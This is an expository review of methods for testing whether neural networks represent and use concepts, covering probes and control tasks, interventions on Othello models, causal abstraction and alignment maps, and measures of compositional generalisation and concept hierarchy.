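A system can give answers that consistently fit a concept while producing them in a way that has little to do with the concept. For example, a network that predicts Othello moves might choose a legal square because it has worked out the board position, or because that square is usually playable at that stage of the game. To find out which, researchers look for a state inside the network that corresponds to the concept, then check whether the answer depends on it.

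*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists three conditions for an internal state to represent a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. Probes test the first condition. Interventions can test the other two, because if a researcher changes the state to misrepresent the property, the system should make a matching mistake in its answer.

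### Decoding the position in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so working out the position from a list of moves takes some calculation.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict legal Othello moves from 20 million games of random legal play. The network saw only the names of the squares, with no information about the board or the rules. After training, its first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained without the games that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all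 possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on sequences it had never seen.

They then trained probes to predict from one layer's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The right comparison is an untrained network, because even random weights preserve some information about the moves. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of the squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% for the untrained network. A probe with its own hidden layer got 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 25% on the untrained network.

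In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the same network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was right on up to 99.6% of squares. The network had seemed to store the position in a complicated form because researchers had labelled the discs by colour. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so to recover its colour a probe has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, which no linear probe can do. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a concept.

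The result doesn't seem limited to one network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned very similar features of the board.

### Checking that the probe has not learned the task itself

A successful probe can mislead too, because it may learn during training to work out the property from other information in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels. One of their tasks was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Cat" might always count as a verb and "ran" as a preposition, whatever the sentence. Knowledge of grammar is no help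 with these labels, so the probe can only memorise them. The measure is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They used representations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, with these results:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

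All three probes are equally good at the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden units could also learn almost any set of random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. On a second task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, a probe of this kind did slightly better with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

Selectivity can also change which layer of a network seems to represent a property best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). This may be because words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps probes predict both real and random tags.

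*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that a low selectivity score means we can't tell whether the probe relied on the property or on something else. It doesn't show that the property is missing. Critics have also questioned the control task, which always gives a word the same tag, whereas in real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) concludes that the ideal system for this task would purely memorise, which makes the task a poor match for one about language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity gave the wrong ranking. A new kind of probe looked like the least selective of those compared because it scored 74.48% on random tags, although another test had shown the opposite. The likely reason is that representations contain the identity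 of each word, so they help with random tags as well.

One alternative is to measure the length of the message needed to convey the labels to someone who already has the representations. A probe that memorises the labels needs a long message. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) argues that this measure distinguishes probes that memorise from those that don't, without special tuning of the probe.

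Another kind of control targets a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers copy them into another run. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by recognising how early a state is. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position. The real probes still did better, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This seems the most convincing kind of control, but it only rules out the shortcut the researchers thought of.

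### Changing the position and watching the moves

Even a perfectly selective probe can't show that the network uses what the probe decodes. Suppose someone adds a unit with no outgoing connections to a language model, and the unit is −1 when the subject of a sentence is a man and +1 when it is a woman. A probe would decode gender from this unit without error, even though the unit would have no effect on the model's output.

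Li and colleagues therefore changed the board position represented inside their Othello network. In a game where square E6 holds a white disc, for example, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output changed to black for E6 and stayed the same for every other square, then let the network continue. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because later layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the original position. If the network relies on the represented position, it should now predict the moves that are legal with a black disc on E6.

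Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with a single addition at each layer:

x′ = x + αp,

where x is the activations, p is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square, and α sets the strength. They did this for 1,000 positions and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves that it included and legal moves that it left out. Without the intervention there were 2.72 errors per position on average. Changing the owner of a disc reduced this to 0.10, and for removing a disc altogether the figure fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

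This is much better evidence than the probe alone, because the predictions changed to the moves that the rules allow on the new board. According to Nanda and colleagues, the original experiment worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, so the network can't have been recalling similar games.

The position doesn't explain everything the network does, however. In the second half of a game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board could be decoded. By then most of the few empty squares are playable, so a simpler rule might be enough. But editing the board in these late positions still changed the predictions correctly, with only 0.11 errors on average. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network uses several mechanisms in parallel.

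The interventions support only the narrow claim that the network understands the position for the purpose of predicting legal moves. A network can depend on the board for that purpose and ignore it when researchers train it on something else, so these results are consistent with Vafa and colleagues' finding that Othello networks did not use the board as the basis for new tasks.

### Sensitivity, specificity and steering

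Large language models have no rulebook to say how an answer should change, which makes such tests harder to score. For a feature such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, researchers want to know whether it responds to its concept (sensitivity) and whether it responds only to its concept (specificity):

sensitivity = bridge inputs with the feature active ÷ all bridge inputs,

specificity = other inputs with the feature inactive ÷ all other inputs.

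Suppose a feature is active for 90 of 100 passages about the bridge and 45 of 900 other passages. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 95% (855/900), but a third of the passages that activate it (45 of 135) are about something else. If the researcher counts only strong activations, the feature might respond to 60 of the bridge passages and none of the others, which would raise specificity to 100% but lower sensitivity to 60%. Templeton and colleagues reported specificity only for strong activations, and Beckmann and Queloz note that their feature may still respond weakly to similar bridges or other San Francisco landmarks.

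Steering means artificially raising or lowering a feature's activation, as in the experiment where the model claimed to be the bridge. The amplified feature also made the model bring conversations on any topic back to the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz draw on accounts of representation that require the feature both to affect the output and to help explain why the model succeeds at tasks involving the bridge. A model that claims to be the bridge isn't succeeding at any task, so this kind of steering shows only that the feature can make the model talk about the bridge.

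In a test closer to the Othello experiment, an experimenter would describe the Golden Gate Bridge, ask the model which city it is in, and replace the model's activity for that bridge with its activity for the Brooklyn Bridge. The model should then answer "New York", and its answers to questions about other things should not change.

### Swapping a state between two runs

Researchers use this kind of replacement to test a hypothesis about a whole calculation. Suppose a network can add three numbers, and we suspect that it first adds a and b and then adds c to the result. The hypothesis is a small graph in which a and b lead to an intermediate value S, and S and c lead to the answer. The test, an interchange intervention, has four steps:

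1. Run the network on 6 + 1 + 5 and record the state that is supposed to hold S, which should be 7.
2. Start a run on 2 + 3 + 4, where S should be 5.
3. Replace the state for S in this run with the recorded one and let the network finish.
4. Compare the answer with the graph's prediction, 7 + 4 = 11.

A different answer would also be informative, because with these numbers each combination of inputs that the copied state might carry over gives a different total.

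| Answer | What the copied state carried over from 6 + 1 + 5 |
|---|---|
| 7 | only b |
| 8 | b and c |
| 9 | nothing |
| 10 | only c |
| 11 | a and b, as predicted |
| 12 | all three numbers |
| 13 | only a |
| 14 | a and c |

One swap could give 11 by luck, so researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs:

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps with the predicted output ÷ all swaps.

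If 180 of 200 swaps give the predicted sum, the accuracy is 0.9. Whether that is a good score depends on the task, since guessing gives about 0.5 when there are two possible answers. A swap between inputs with the same value of S tests very little, because the predicted answer doesn't change.

The theory behind this is called causal abstraction. Let L be the network and H the graph. A function τ translates states of the network into values in the graph, and a function ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the graph. H is an abstraction of L if

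τ(Run(L with intervention i)) = Run(H with intervention ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In other words, changing the network and then translating the result has to give the same values as making the corresponding change in the graph. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that such a match does not say where the network represents each variable. A constructive abstraction does, because it also assigns each variable in the graph its own separate group of units.

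### Several graphs can fit the same network

Even if every swap gives 11 where it should, the network may not have added a and b at that point. The state could hold the two numbers separately, as the pair (6, 1), and the network could do all the addition later. The swap would still give 6 + 1 + 4 = 11, and swaps with other pairs of inputs would also give the right sums. An assessor could test this by comparing the states for 6 + 1 and 5 + 2, which should be the same if the state holds only the sum.

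Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that researchers can match many different algorithms to the same network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignments between two causal models are not unique, so a single graph may also fit in several places or in several ways. A rival graph that scores about as well as the preferred one is a sign of trouble, but a researcher who tests only one graph will never see it. A high score should therefore count for much more when it is reported with the scores of plausible alternatives.

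### A map that can make any graph fit

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of units. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is yes if both pairs match, such as two matching shapes and two matching faces, or if neither pair does. An obvious graph for this task has one intermediate variable for whether each pair matches, and its output depends on whether the two variables agree. Earlier work found no separate units for these variables, but they appeared after the axes used to describe a layer's activations were rotated.

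The rotation is an example of an alignment map, φ. The researcher applies φ to the activations, swaps some of the resulting coordinates, and applies the inverse, φ⁻¹, before the network continues. A method called distributed alignment search adjusts φ until the swaps agree with the graph as often as possible. It therefore looks for the map most favourable to the hypothesis, and how much this matters depends on which maps it can choose from.

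Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restriction on the maps, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof needs a few further assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- some state of each layer can produce each possible output;
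- the network is large enough for the graph to fit.

In the addition network, for example, if no layer loses information, the inputs 2 + 3 + 4 and 6 + 1 + 5 can each be identified exactly from their activations. After a swap, the combined coordinates can be enough for φ⁻¹ to determine which numbers came from which run. A flexible enough φ⁻¹ can then select activations that make the network answer 11, even if the network itself never computes a + b. The researcher would then be crediting the network with a computation that the map performs.

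The experiments show that this can happen in practice. One task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed graph has a single intermediate variable for the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues used flexible maps to match this graph perfectly to Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task. On the task with pairs of objects, they reached more than 80% with an untrained network.

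They also found that flexible maps can hide real differences. With rotations, the trained network's intermediate results were easy to find in the early layers and much harder to find in the third, but with flexible maps this difference disappeared. However, the theorem only guarantees that a suitable map exists. For one of the three graphs they tried on this task, accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing, even with their flexible maps.

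### Restricting the maps

The obvious response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations or other linear maps. As the largest Pythia model in the experiment trained, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while the most flexible maps scored near 100% from the start. This result favors linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot justify the preference formally, and a linear map will miss any concept that a network stores non-linearly. This dilemma, which gives their paper its title, may be less pressing for language models than for other networks. Geiger and colleagues write that nobody has yet found a non-linear representation of such a variable in a large pretrained language model, although small recurrent networks do have them.

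Geiger and colleagues reply to the theorem. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some map exists, because the map gives a researcher control over the network. But they deny that every such implementation explains much. An explanation should help predict what the system will do with new inputs. For example, if a child compares a pair of shapes with a pair of faces by judging each pair and then comparing the judgments, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. A map that picks out states the network itself uses probably gives reason to expect the same of the network, but a contrived map does not.

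This seems the right test, and an experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports it. The flexible map that had worked so well did badly when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. Assessors should therefore always score a map on kinds of input it wasn't trained on. A map that passes could still be misleading, but it at least reflects something that extends beyond the training examples.

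### Linear maps can also create a connection

Restricting the maps does not fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network, one that separates the inputs and one that controls the output. The paper's example is an absurd grammar rule under which "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are".

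Some invented numbers show how this works. Let g be −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and suppose that the network never uses g to choose a verb. Let n control the verb, which is plural when n is positive. Both sentences have singular subjects, so n = −1 in each. The map replaces g and n with two new coordinates:

u = g and v = n − 1.5g.

No information is lost, because n can be recovered as v + 1.5u. For the man, u = −1 and v = 0.5. Replacing his u with +1, the value from the sentence about the woman, and converting back gives n = 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, which makes the verb plural. Gender appears to control the verb in this test only because the researcher's formula links the two.

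Sutter, Yao and colleagues found maps of this kind for the grammar example in Pythia-1b. They also found them for a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously, that Llama 3.1 8B carries ones when it adds, as people do. Adding 27 and 64 this way means carrying a one into the tens column. If the model does this, swapping in the "no carry" state from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Rotations did not produce this effect, but slightly more flexible linear maps did.

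The researchers then removed the two directions that the map had used. The model's accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.12% on average. The model could evidently add without these directions, although other components may have compensated for their loss.

A second check is to plot the inputs along these directions. For a genuine dependence, such as a verb's agreement with a singular or plural subject, inputs lay in the region that produces the matching output. For false dependences, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that controlled the output. High intervention accuracy combined with a failure on either check suggests that the network contains the information but doesn't use it in the way the graph shows.

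### Interventions that create unnatural states

An intervention can also put a network into a state that no ordinary input would produce, as steering did with the bridge feature. A swap is less likely to do this because both parts come from real inputs, but the combination may still be new to the network. Makelov and colleagues described directions that are inactive on normal inputs and affect the output only when an intervention activates them. A swap that works through such a direction shows something the network could do, but this may have nothing to do with how it normally reaches its answers.

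Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention can use directions with no direct effect on the output and still be faithful to the network. Grant and colleagues distinguish between departures from normal activity that are harmless and those that activate hidden pathways. An assessor can check whether the altered activations fall within the range that ordinary inputs produce, and whether the effect persists at normal strength. Passing these checks is not conclusive. In the grammar example, the altered state may be normal for a sentence with a plural subject, but it is wrong for a sentence about one woman.

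### Systems with concepts built in

Researchers don't need to search for an alignment if the designer decides in advance which part of the system stands for which concept. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) contrasts methods that explain a finished network from outside with networks whose structure provides the explanation. One family of self-interpretable networks uses concepts that people can understand as part of its internal representations.

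A concept bottleneck model is a simple case. One part of the network turns a photograph of a bird into scores for a list of concepts chosen by the designer, and another part chooses the species from those scores alone. For example, the second part might compute

duck score = 2 × webbed feet + 1 × flat bill − 1 × hooked beak.

A photograph with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 gets a duck score of 1.8 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 2.5. Setting the value for webbed feet to 0 lowers this score to 0.7. If the heron score is 1.2, the answer changes from duck to heron, and anyone can see why without training a probe or an alignment map.

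In an explicit concept graph, the designer also specifies how the concepts depend on each other. A program for diagnosing cars might link the thermostat to coolant flow, and coolant flow to engine temperature. Someone inspecting the program can set the thermostat to "faulty" and see exactly what it infers.

This clarity comes from limiting the system to concepts its designer included. If the car program has no entry for a leaking hose, it can only diagnose some other fault. The bird model can't use tail shape if that isn't on its list, even when it is the best way to tell two species apart. Someone also has to label the training examples for every concept. And the designer may choose less useful concepts than a network would find by itself. A designer would probably have given an Othello program the concepts of black and white discs, but the trained network used "mine" and "yours".

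Built-in concepts also provide weaker evidence of understanding. If the answer depends on webbed feet because the designer built in that dependence, it shows that the designer understood something about ducks. The system only had to learn to recognise the concepts, and the part that does this may be as hard to inspect as any other network. A score labelled "webbed feet" might actually depend on water in the background. Ji and colleagues warn of a similar problem in networks that output how much each input contributed to an answer, where the intermediate values can reflect spurious correlations unless the design rules them out.

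An assessor can still use behavioural tests, such as showing the bird model a duck on grass to see whether the score for webbed feet drops. The assessor could also round every concept score to 0 or 1. If accuracy falls sharply, the exact values probably carried information that the concept names don't cover.

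## Measuring composition and hierarchy

The interventions on the Othello network changed one square at a time, and most of the other tests have also examined one concept at a time. But concepts combine. Someone who understands "red" and "circle" should know what a red circle is without ever having seen one. Researchers make three claims about systems that seem to do this:

- the system handles new combinations of familiar parts, an ability known as compositional generalisation;
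- the system builds its representation of a whole from representations of the parts;
- the system's concepts form a hierarchy from general to specific, as "shape", "circle" and "red circle" do.

The first claim is about behaviour, but the other two are about the system's internals and can be false even when the system passes a behavioural test.

### Composing inputs into outputs

In *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*, Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024) base their account of understanding on composition, which they define broadly as any process in which a subject produces an output from a list of inputs. A person composes two statements into a third when they hear that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, and conclude that Socrates is mortal. A program also composes its inputs when it takes a search engine and an instruction and returns a report.

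On this account, a set of pairs characterises a subject's understanding of an object O:

S = {(inputs, output), for all inputs that the verifier considers relevant to O}.

The verifier is whoever assesses the understanding. To find out whether Charlie understands that the sky is blue, a verifier might ask him what causes the colour. A more demanding verifier might ask him to show them the blue sky of the Moon, to see whether he realises this is impossible.

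LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, also composes in this sense, because it takes a number of seconds and returns a distance. The definition sets no threshold for understanding, and it doesn't require new combinations of parts unless the verifier asks about them. A verifier who asked only about whole seconds would find nothing wrong with LOOK-UP. Verifiers can also be mistaken. Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik imagine a person who can't tell English from French and concludes that a language model understands English after watching it process French.

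Readers who want an objective theory can treat the verifier as a placeholder for one. Nobody has such a theory, so in practice an assessor who measures composition has to decide what the parts are.

### Familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations

Researchers usually train a system on some combinations and test it on others. A well-known example is SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018. The system has to translate commands into sequences of actions, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. Neural networks did almost perfectly when the researchers divided the commands at random between training and testing. But when "jump" appeared in training only by itself, the networks got almost every longer command with "jump" wrong, even though they had learned "walk twice" and "run twice".

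Researchers chose such divisions, or splits, by intuition, so they couldn't easily tell how new the test combinations were. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) introduced a way to measure this in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*. They call the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. Suppose a system trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and is tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?" The test questions use exactly the same atoms as the training questions, but in different compounds.

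To build a split like this from a large dataset, a researcher would:

1. list the atoms and record which atoms and compounds occur in each example;
2. divide the examples into a training set and a test set;
3. swap examples between the sets until the atoms are about equally common in both and the compounds differ as much as possible.

The comparison in step three uses the Chernoff coefficient, a measure of how much two distributions overlap. If pₖ is the share of item k in the training set and qₖ is its share in the test set, then

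C_α = Σ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α),

atom divergence = 1 − C₀.₅, calculated over atoms,

compound divergence = 1 − C₀.₁, calculated over compounds.

Both divergences run from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (nothing in common). The exponent of 0.1 makes the compound divergence depend mostly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. Suppose there are only two compounds, A and B, and the test set is 90% A and 10% B. If the training set is 10% A and 90% B, the compound divergence is only 0.15 (it would be 0.40 with an exponent of 0.5), although the proportions are reversed. If A never occurs in training, the compound divergence rises to 0.87.

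Keysers and colleagues applied this method to CFQ, a dataset they made of 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. The system has to translate each question, such as which costume designer of E.T. married the cinematographer of Mannequin, into a database query. A program generated the questions from a fixed set of rules, so the researchers could treat the rules as atoms and know exactly which combinations each question contained. They kept the atom divergence at or below 0.02 and made the compound divergence as large as they could. They also measured both divergences for splits other researchers had proposed.

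| How the test set differs | CFQ: atoms | CFQ: compounds | SCAN: atoms | SCAN: compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random division | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.047 |
| Longer outputs | 0.033 | 0.176 | 0.034 | 0.437 |
| Longer inputs | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.106 | 0.380 |
| New output patterns | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.221 |
| New input patterns | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.240 |
| Maximum compound divergence | 0.020 | 0.694 to 0.713 | 0.014 to 0.020 | 0.734 to 0.736 |

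The CFQ test with new question patterns has a compound divergence of only 0.005, so it contains hardly any new combinations of parts. On SCAN, the split with longer inputs has an atom divergence of 0.106, about five times the accepted limit, so a network that fails it may simply have had too little practice with some of the parts.

Keysers and colleagues found that three standard kinds of network failed to generalise compositionally, and that their accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. *-CFQ* (2020) reports the same relationship for networks designed for compositional generalisation. An accuracy score is therefore hard to interpret without the compound divergence of the test, since a system can score higher just because its test contained fewer new combinations. Length may also explain some of the failures, because in the hardest CFQ splits the training outputs were on average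 only 73% to 84% as long as the test outputs.

Other researchers have adapted the method to data that was not generated by a fixed set of rules. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) requires only that every atom appear at least once in training, then swaps pairs of examples until no swap increases the compound divergence. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) uses the 97 verb classes and 300 noun classes labelled in its dataset as atoms. A system might train on examples of cutting bread and washing a knife, then be tested on an example of washing bread.

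All these splits assume that the learner has the same atoms as the assessor. "Grandmother" might be a single atom to one learner and a combination of "mother" and "parent" to another. If the assessor's list of atoms is wrong for a learner, a test of new combinations might contain nothing new to that learner, or might contain parts it has never learned.

### The compositionality gap and later models

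In *Human-like Systematic Generalization Through a Meta-Learning Neural Network* (2023), Lake and Baroni showed that an ordinary kind of network can learn to combine parts systematically if it is trained to do so. They trained it on a long series of small invented languages. In each one, it was given a few examples of what the words meant and had to interpret new phrases. The trained network did about as well as people on a similar test, and very well on SCAN commands with a newly learned verb. It still failed when the test required longer outputs than those in its training. The study refutes the claim that such networks can't generalise compositionally, but it doesn't show that ordinary training teaches them to.

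Large language models are harder to test with splits, because the assessor needs to know every combination in the training data. Developers train these models on much of the public internet, which includes SCAN and CFQ, so a correct answer might come from memory. An assessor can instead invent a verb, such as "dax", define it, and then ask for "dax twice", which the model is very unlikely to have seen.

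Another way is to test the parts and the combination separately. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), Press and colleagues asked two-part questions such as "Who was pope in the year Mary Shelley was born?" A model that knows that she was born in 1797, and that Pius VI was pope in 1797, knows enough to answer. The measure is

compositionality gap = combined questions answered wrongly ÷ questions whose parts the model answered correctly,

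where the top line counts only questions whose parts the model answered correctly. If a model gets both parts right for 80 questions and the combined answer right for 48 of them, the gap is 32/80, or 40%. That is roughly what Press and colleagues found for GPT-3 models. Larger models knew more facts, but the gap did not shrink. It did shrink when the models wrote out the intermediate steps.

Models from 2025 and 2026 usually write out many steps before answering, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to their performance. The recent ARC puzzles are more relevant because their rules often combine simple ideas, such as colour and position, in unusual ways. The models that Beger and colleagues tested in 2026 could often solve these puzzles but then failed other tasks that used the same rule. The study did not test the simple ideas separately, so it is hard to say how much of this was a failure of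 composition. To measure that, an assessor would need to test each idea on its own first, as researchers do when they measure the compositionality gap.

### Building a representation from its parts

None of these tests show how a system represents a combination. A model might have one representation for "red circle" that has nothing to do with its representations of "red" and "circle". Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed a way to check, called tree reconstruction error. It assumes that the assessor already knows how each input breaks down into basic parts, or primitives. The assessor also chooses a composition function, such as addition, and a way to measure distance. The steps are:

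1. Record the system's representation f(x) of each input x.
2. Give each primitive a vector, and compose these vectors to get a predicted representation for each input.
3. Adjust the vectors until the predictions are as close as possible to the recorded representations.
4. Average the distances that remain.

With f̂(x) for the prediction and δ for the distance, the result for n inputs is

tree reconstruction error = (1/n) Σ δ(f(x), f̂(x)).

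Suppose the vector for "red" is (1, 0) and the vector for "circle" is (0, −1). Adding them gives a predicted vector of (1, −1) for a red circle. If the system's actual vector for a red circle is (1.2, −0.9), the error is √(0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.22.

With only one object, however, the assessor could remove the error by changing the vector for "red" to (1.2, 0.1), so the test needs several objects that share parts.

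| Object | Sum of the parts | Observed representation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, −1) | (1.2, −0.9) | 0.22 |
| Red square | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | 0 |
| Blue square | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 0 |

Now a change to the vector for "red" that reduces the error on the red circle increases the error on the red square. No choice of vectors gives an average error below 0.056, a quarter of 0.22. The error could be 0 only if the step from square to circle were the same for red objects as for blue ones.

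Whether 0.056 is small depends on how far apart the representations are in general. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) therefore divides the error by the error for randomly assigned attributes. A ratio near 1 means the real attributes explain the representations no better than random ones. Hewitt and Liang applied the same idea when they used random labels to check probes.

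*Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) applies a version of this test to language models, using the model's own representations of the parts. It searches for a function that predicts the model's representation of a phrase from its representations of the phrase's two halves. This makes the test stricter in one respect, because the assessor can't choose convenient vectors for the parts.

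### Choosing the composition function

The error depends heavily on which composition functions the assessor allows. Andreas proves that if every input has its own breakdown into parts, some function always gives an error of 0. This function works like a lookup table, returning the system's own representation of a red circle for "red" and "circle", and doing the same for every other pair. Even a system with random representations would get a perfect score. Flexible alignment maps cause the same problem in tests of what a network computes, and the same remedy should help here. An assessor can fit the function on some combinations and measure the error on others, for which the table would have no entry.

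A function can also be too simple. Addition ignores order, so it gives "a green square and a blue triangle" the same representation as "a green triangle and a blue square". To avoid this, Andreas used

θ₁ ∗ θ₂ = Aθ₁ + Bθ₂,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the representations of the two parts and A and B are matrices fitted to the data. Because the first part goes through a different matrix from the second, their order matters.

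Many combinations are also more complicated than a list of properties. In "large mouse", for example, "large" means large for a mouse, which is much smaller than large for an elephant. *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (2020) found that most measures treat such combinations as failures of composition, but that tree reconstruction error can recognise them if the assessor chooses the right function for combining the parts. A high error may therefore mean only that the system combines the parts in a way the assessor did not try.

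An assessor should hope for a high error on some phrases, such as "nest egg", because someone who built the meaning of that phrase from "nest" and "egg" would misunderstand it. Andreas measured the error for two-word phrases, using vectors learned from news text and composing them by addition. "Application form", "polo shirt" and "research project" had the lowest errors, and "fine line", "lip service" and "nest egg" had the highest. But the errors agreed only loosely with people's judgments, with a correlation of −0.34 between a phrase's error and how compositional people thought it was.

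### When behaviour and representations disagree

Andreas tested whether good generalisation requires compositional representations. If it did, an assessor could measure either one in place of the other. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks that had to develop their own code. In each pair, a speaker network saw two objects, each with two attributes, and sent a string of characters to a listener network, which had to work out what the objects were. Andreas kept a third of the possible combinations out of training.

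Codes with a lower tree reconstruction error did lose less reward on new combinations (r = 0.50 between the error and the loss). But two of the codes generalised about equally well despite very different errors:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Tree reconstruction error | 4.30 | 2.96 |
| Reward on familiar combinations | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Reward on new combinations | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Andreas concludes that a low error is not necessary for good generalisation. This seems right for the kind of composition he measured, although code A might be compositional in some way his function could not capture.

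Compositional representations can also exist without the behaviour. Codes with low reconstruction errors tended to earn less reward overall, largely because many were trivial. If a speaker sends the same message for every pair of objects, its code is very easy to reconstruct, but the listener learns nothing from it. In an experiment with coloured digits, the error was also low early in training, when the network's representations hardly distinguished one image from another.

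As with a successful probe, even an error of 0 doesn't show that the network uses the representation. To test this, a researcher could replace the "red" part with "blue" and check that the network now answers as if it had seen a blue circle. A low error supports a claim of compositional understanding only when the system also handles new combinations and an intervention shows that it uses the representation to do so.

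### What a parent and child should have in common

The third claim concerns concepts that are more or less general. "Tennis" is more general than "tennis racket", so researchers call it the parent and "tennis racket" the child. A photograph of a tennis racket normally has something to do with tennis, even though a racket isn't a kind of tennis. In a system with this hierarchy, the feature for tennis should be active whenever the feature for tennis rackets is.

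Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, describe what the relation should look like geometrically. After a suitable rescaling of the space, the vector for the parent should be at right angles to the difference between child and parent:

parent · (child − parent) = 0.

If "animal" is (2, 0) and "dog" is (2, 1), the difference is (0, 1), and the dot product of "animal" with that difference is 2 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. "Dog" is therefore "animal" plus a perpendicular component, so replacing one animal with another does not make the representation more or less animal-like. Park and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma and Llama 3, using concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

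A network may have such a hierarchy without it being possible for a sparse autoencoder to recover it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of examples and ask whether the set of inputs that activates some group of neurons in the autoencoder can match it. They distinguish three levels of success:

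- detection, where every example of the concept activates all the neurons in the group;
- separation, where the examples of the concept do this and no other examples in the data do;
- approximation, where the region that activates the group also fits the concept closely in parts of the space with no data.

Suppose a network places two dogs at 1 and 3 on a line, a cat at 2 and a car at 5. A neuron that is active below 4 separates the animals from the car. It also detects both dogs, but doesn't separate them from the cat. In a standard autoencoder, each neuron is active on one side of a boundary, so the points where several neurons are all active form an unbroken stretch of the line. If that stretch includes both dogs, it also includes the cat. The autoencoder can therefore learn the parent, "animal", but not the child, "dog". It can learn "cat", but only by combining two neurons, such as one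 active above 1.5 and one active below 2.5.

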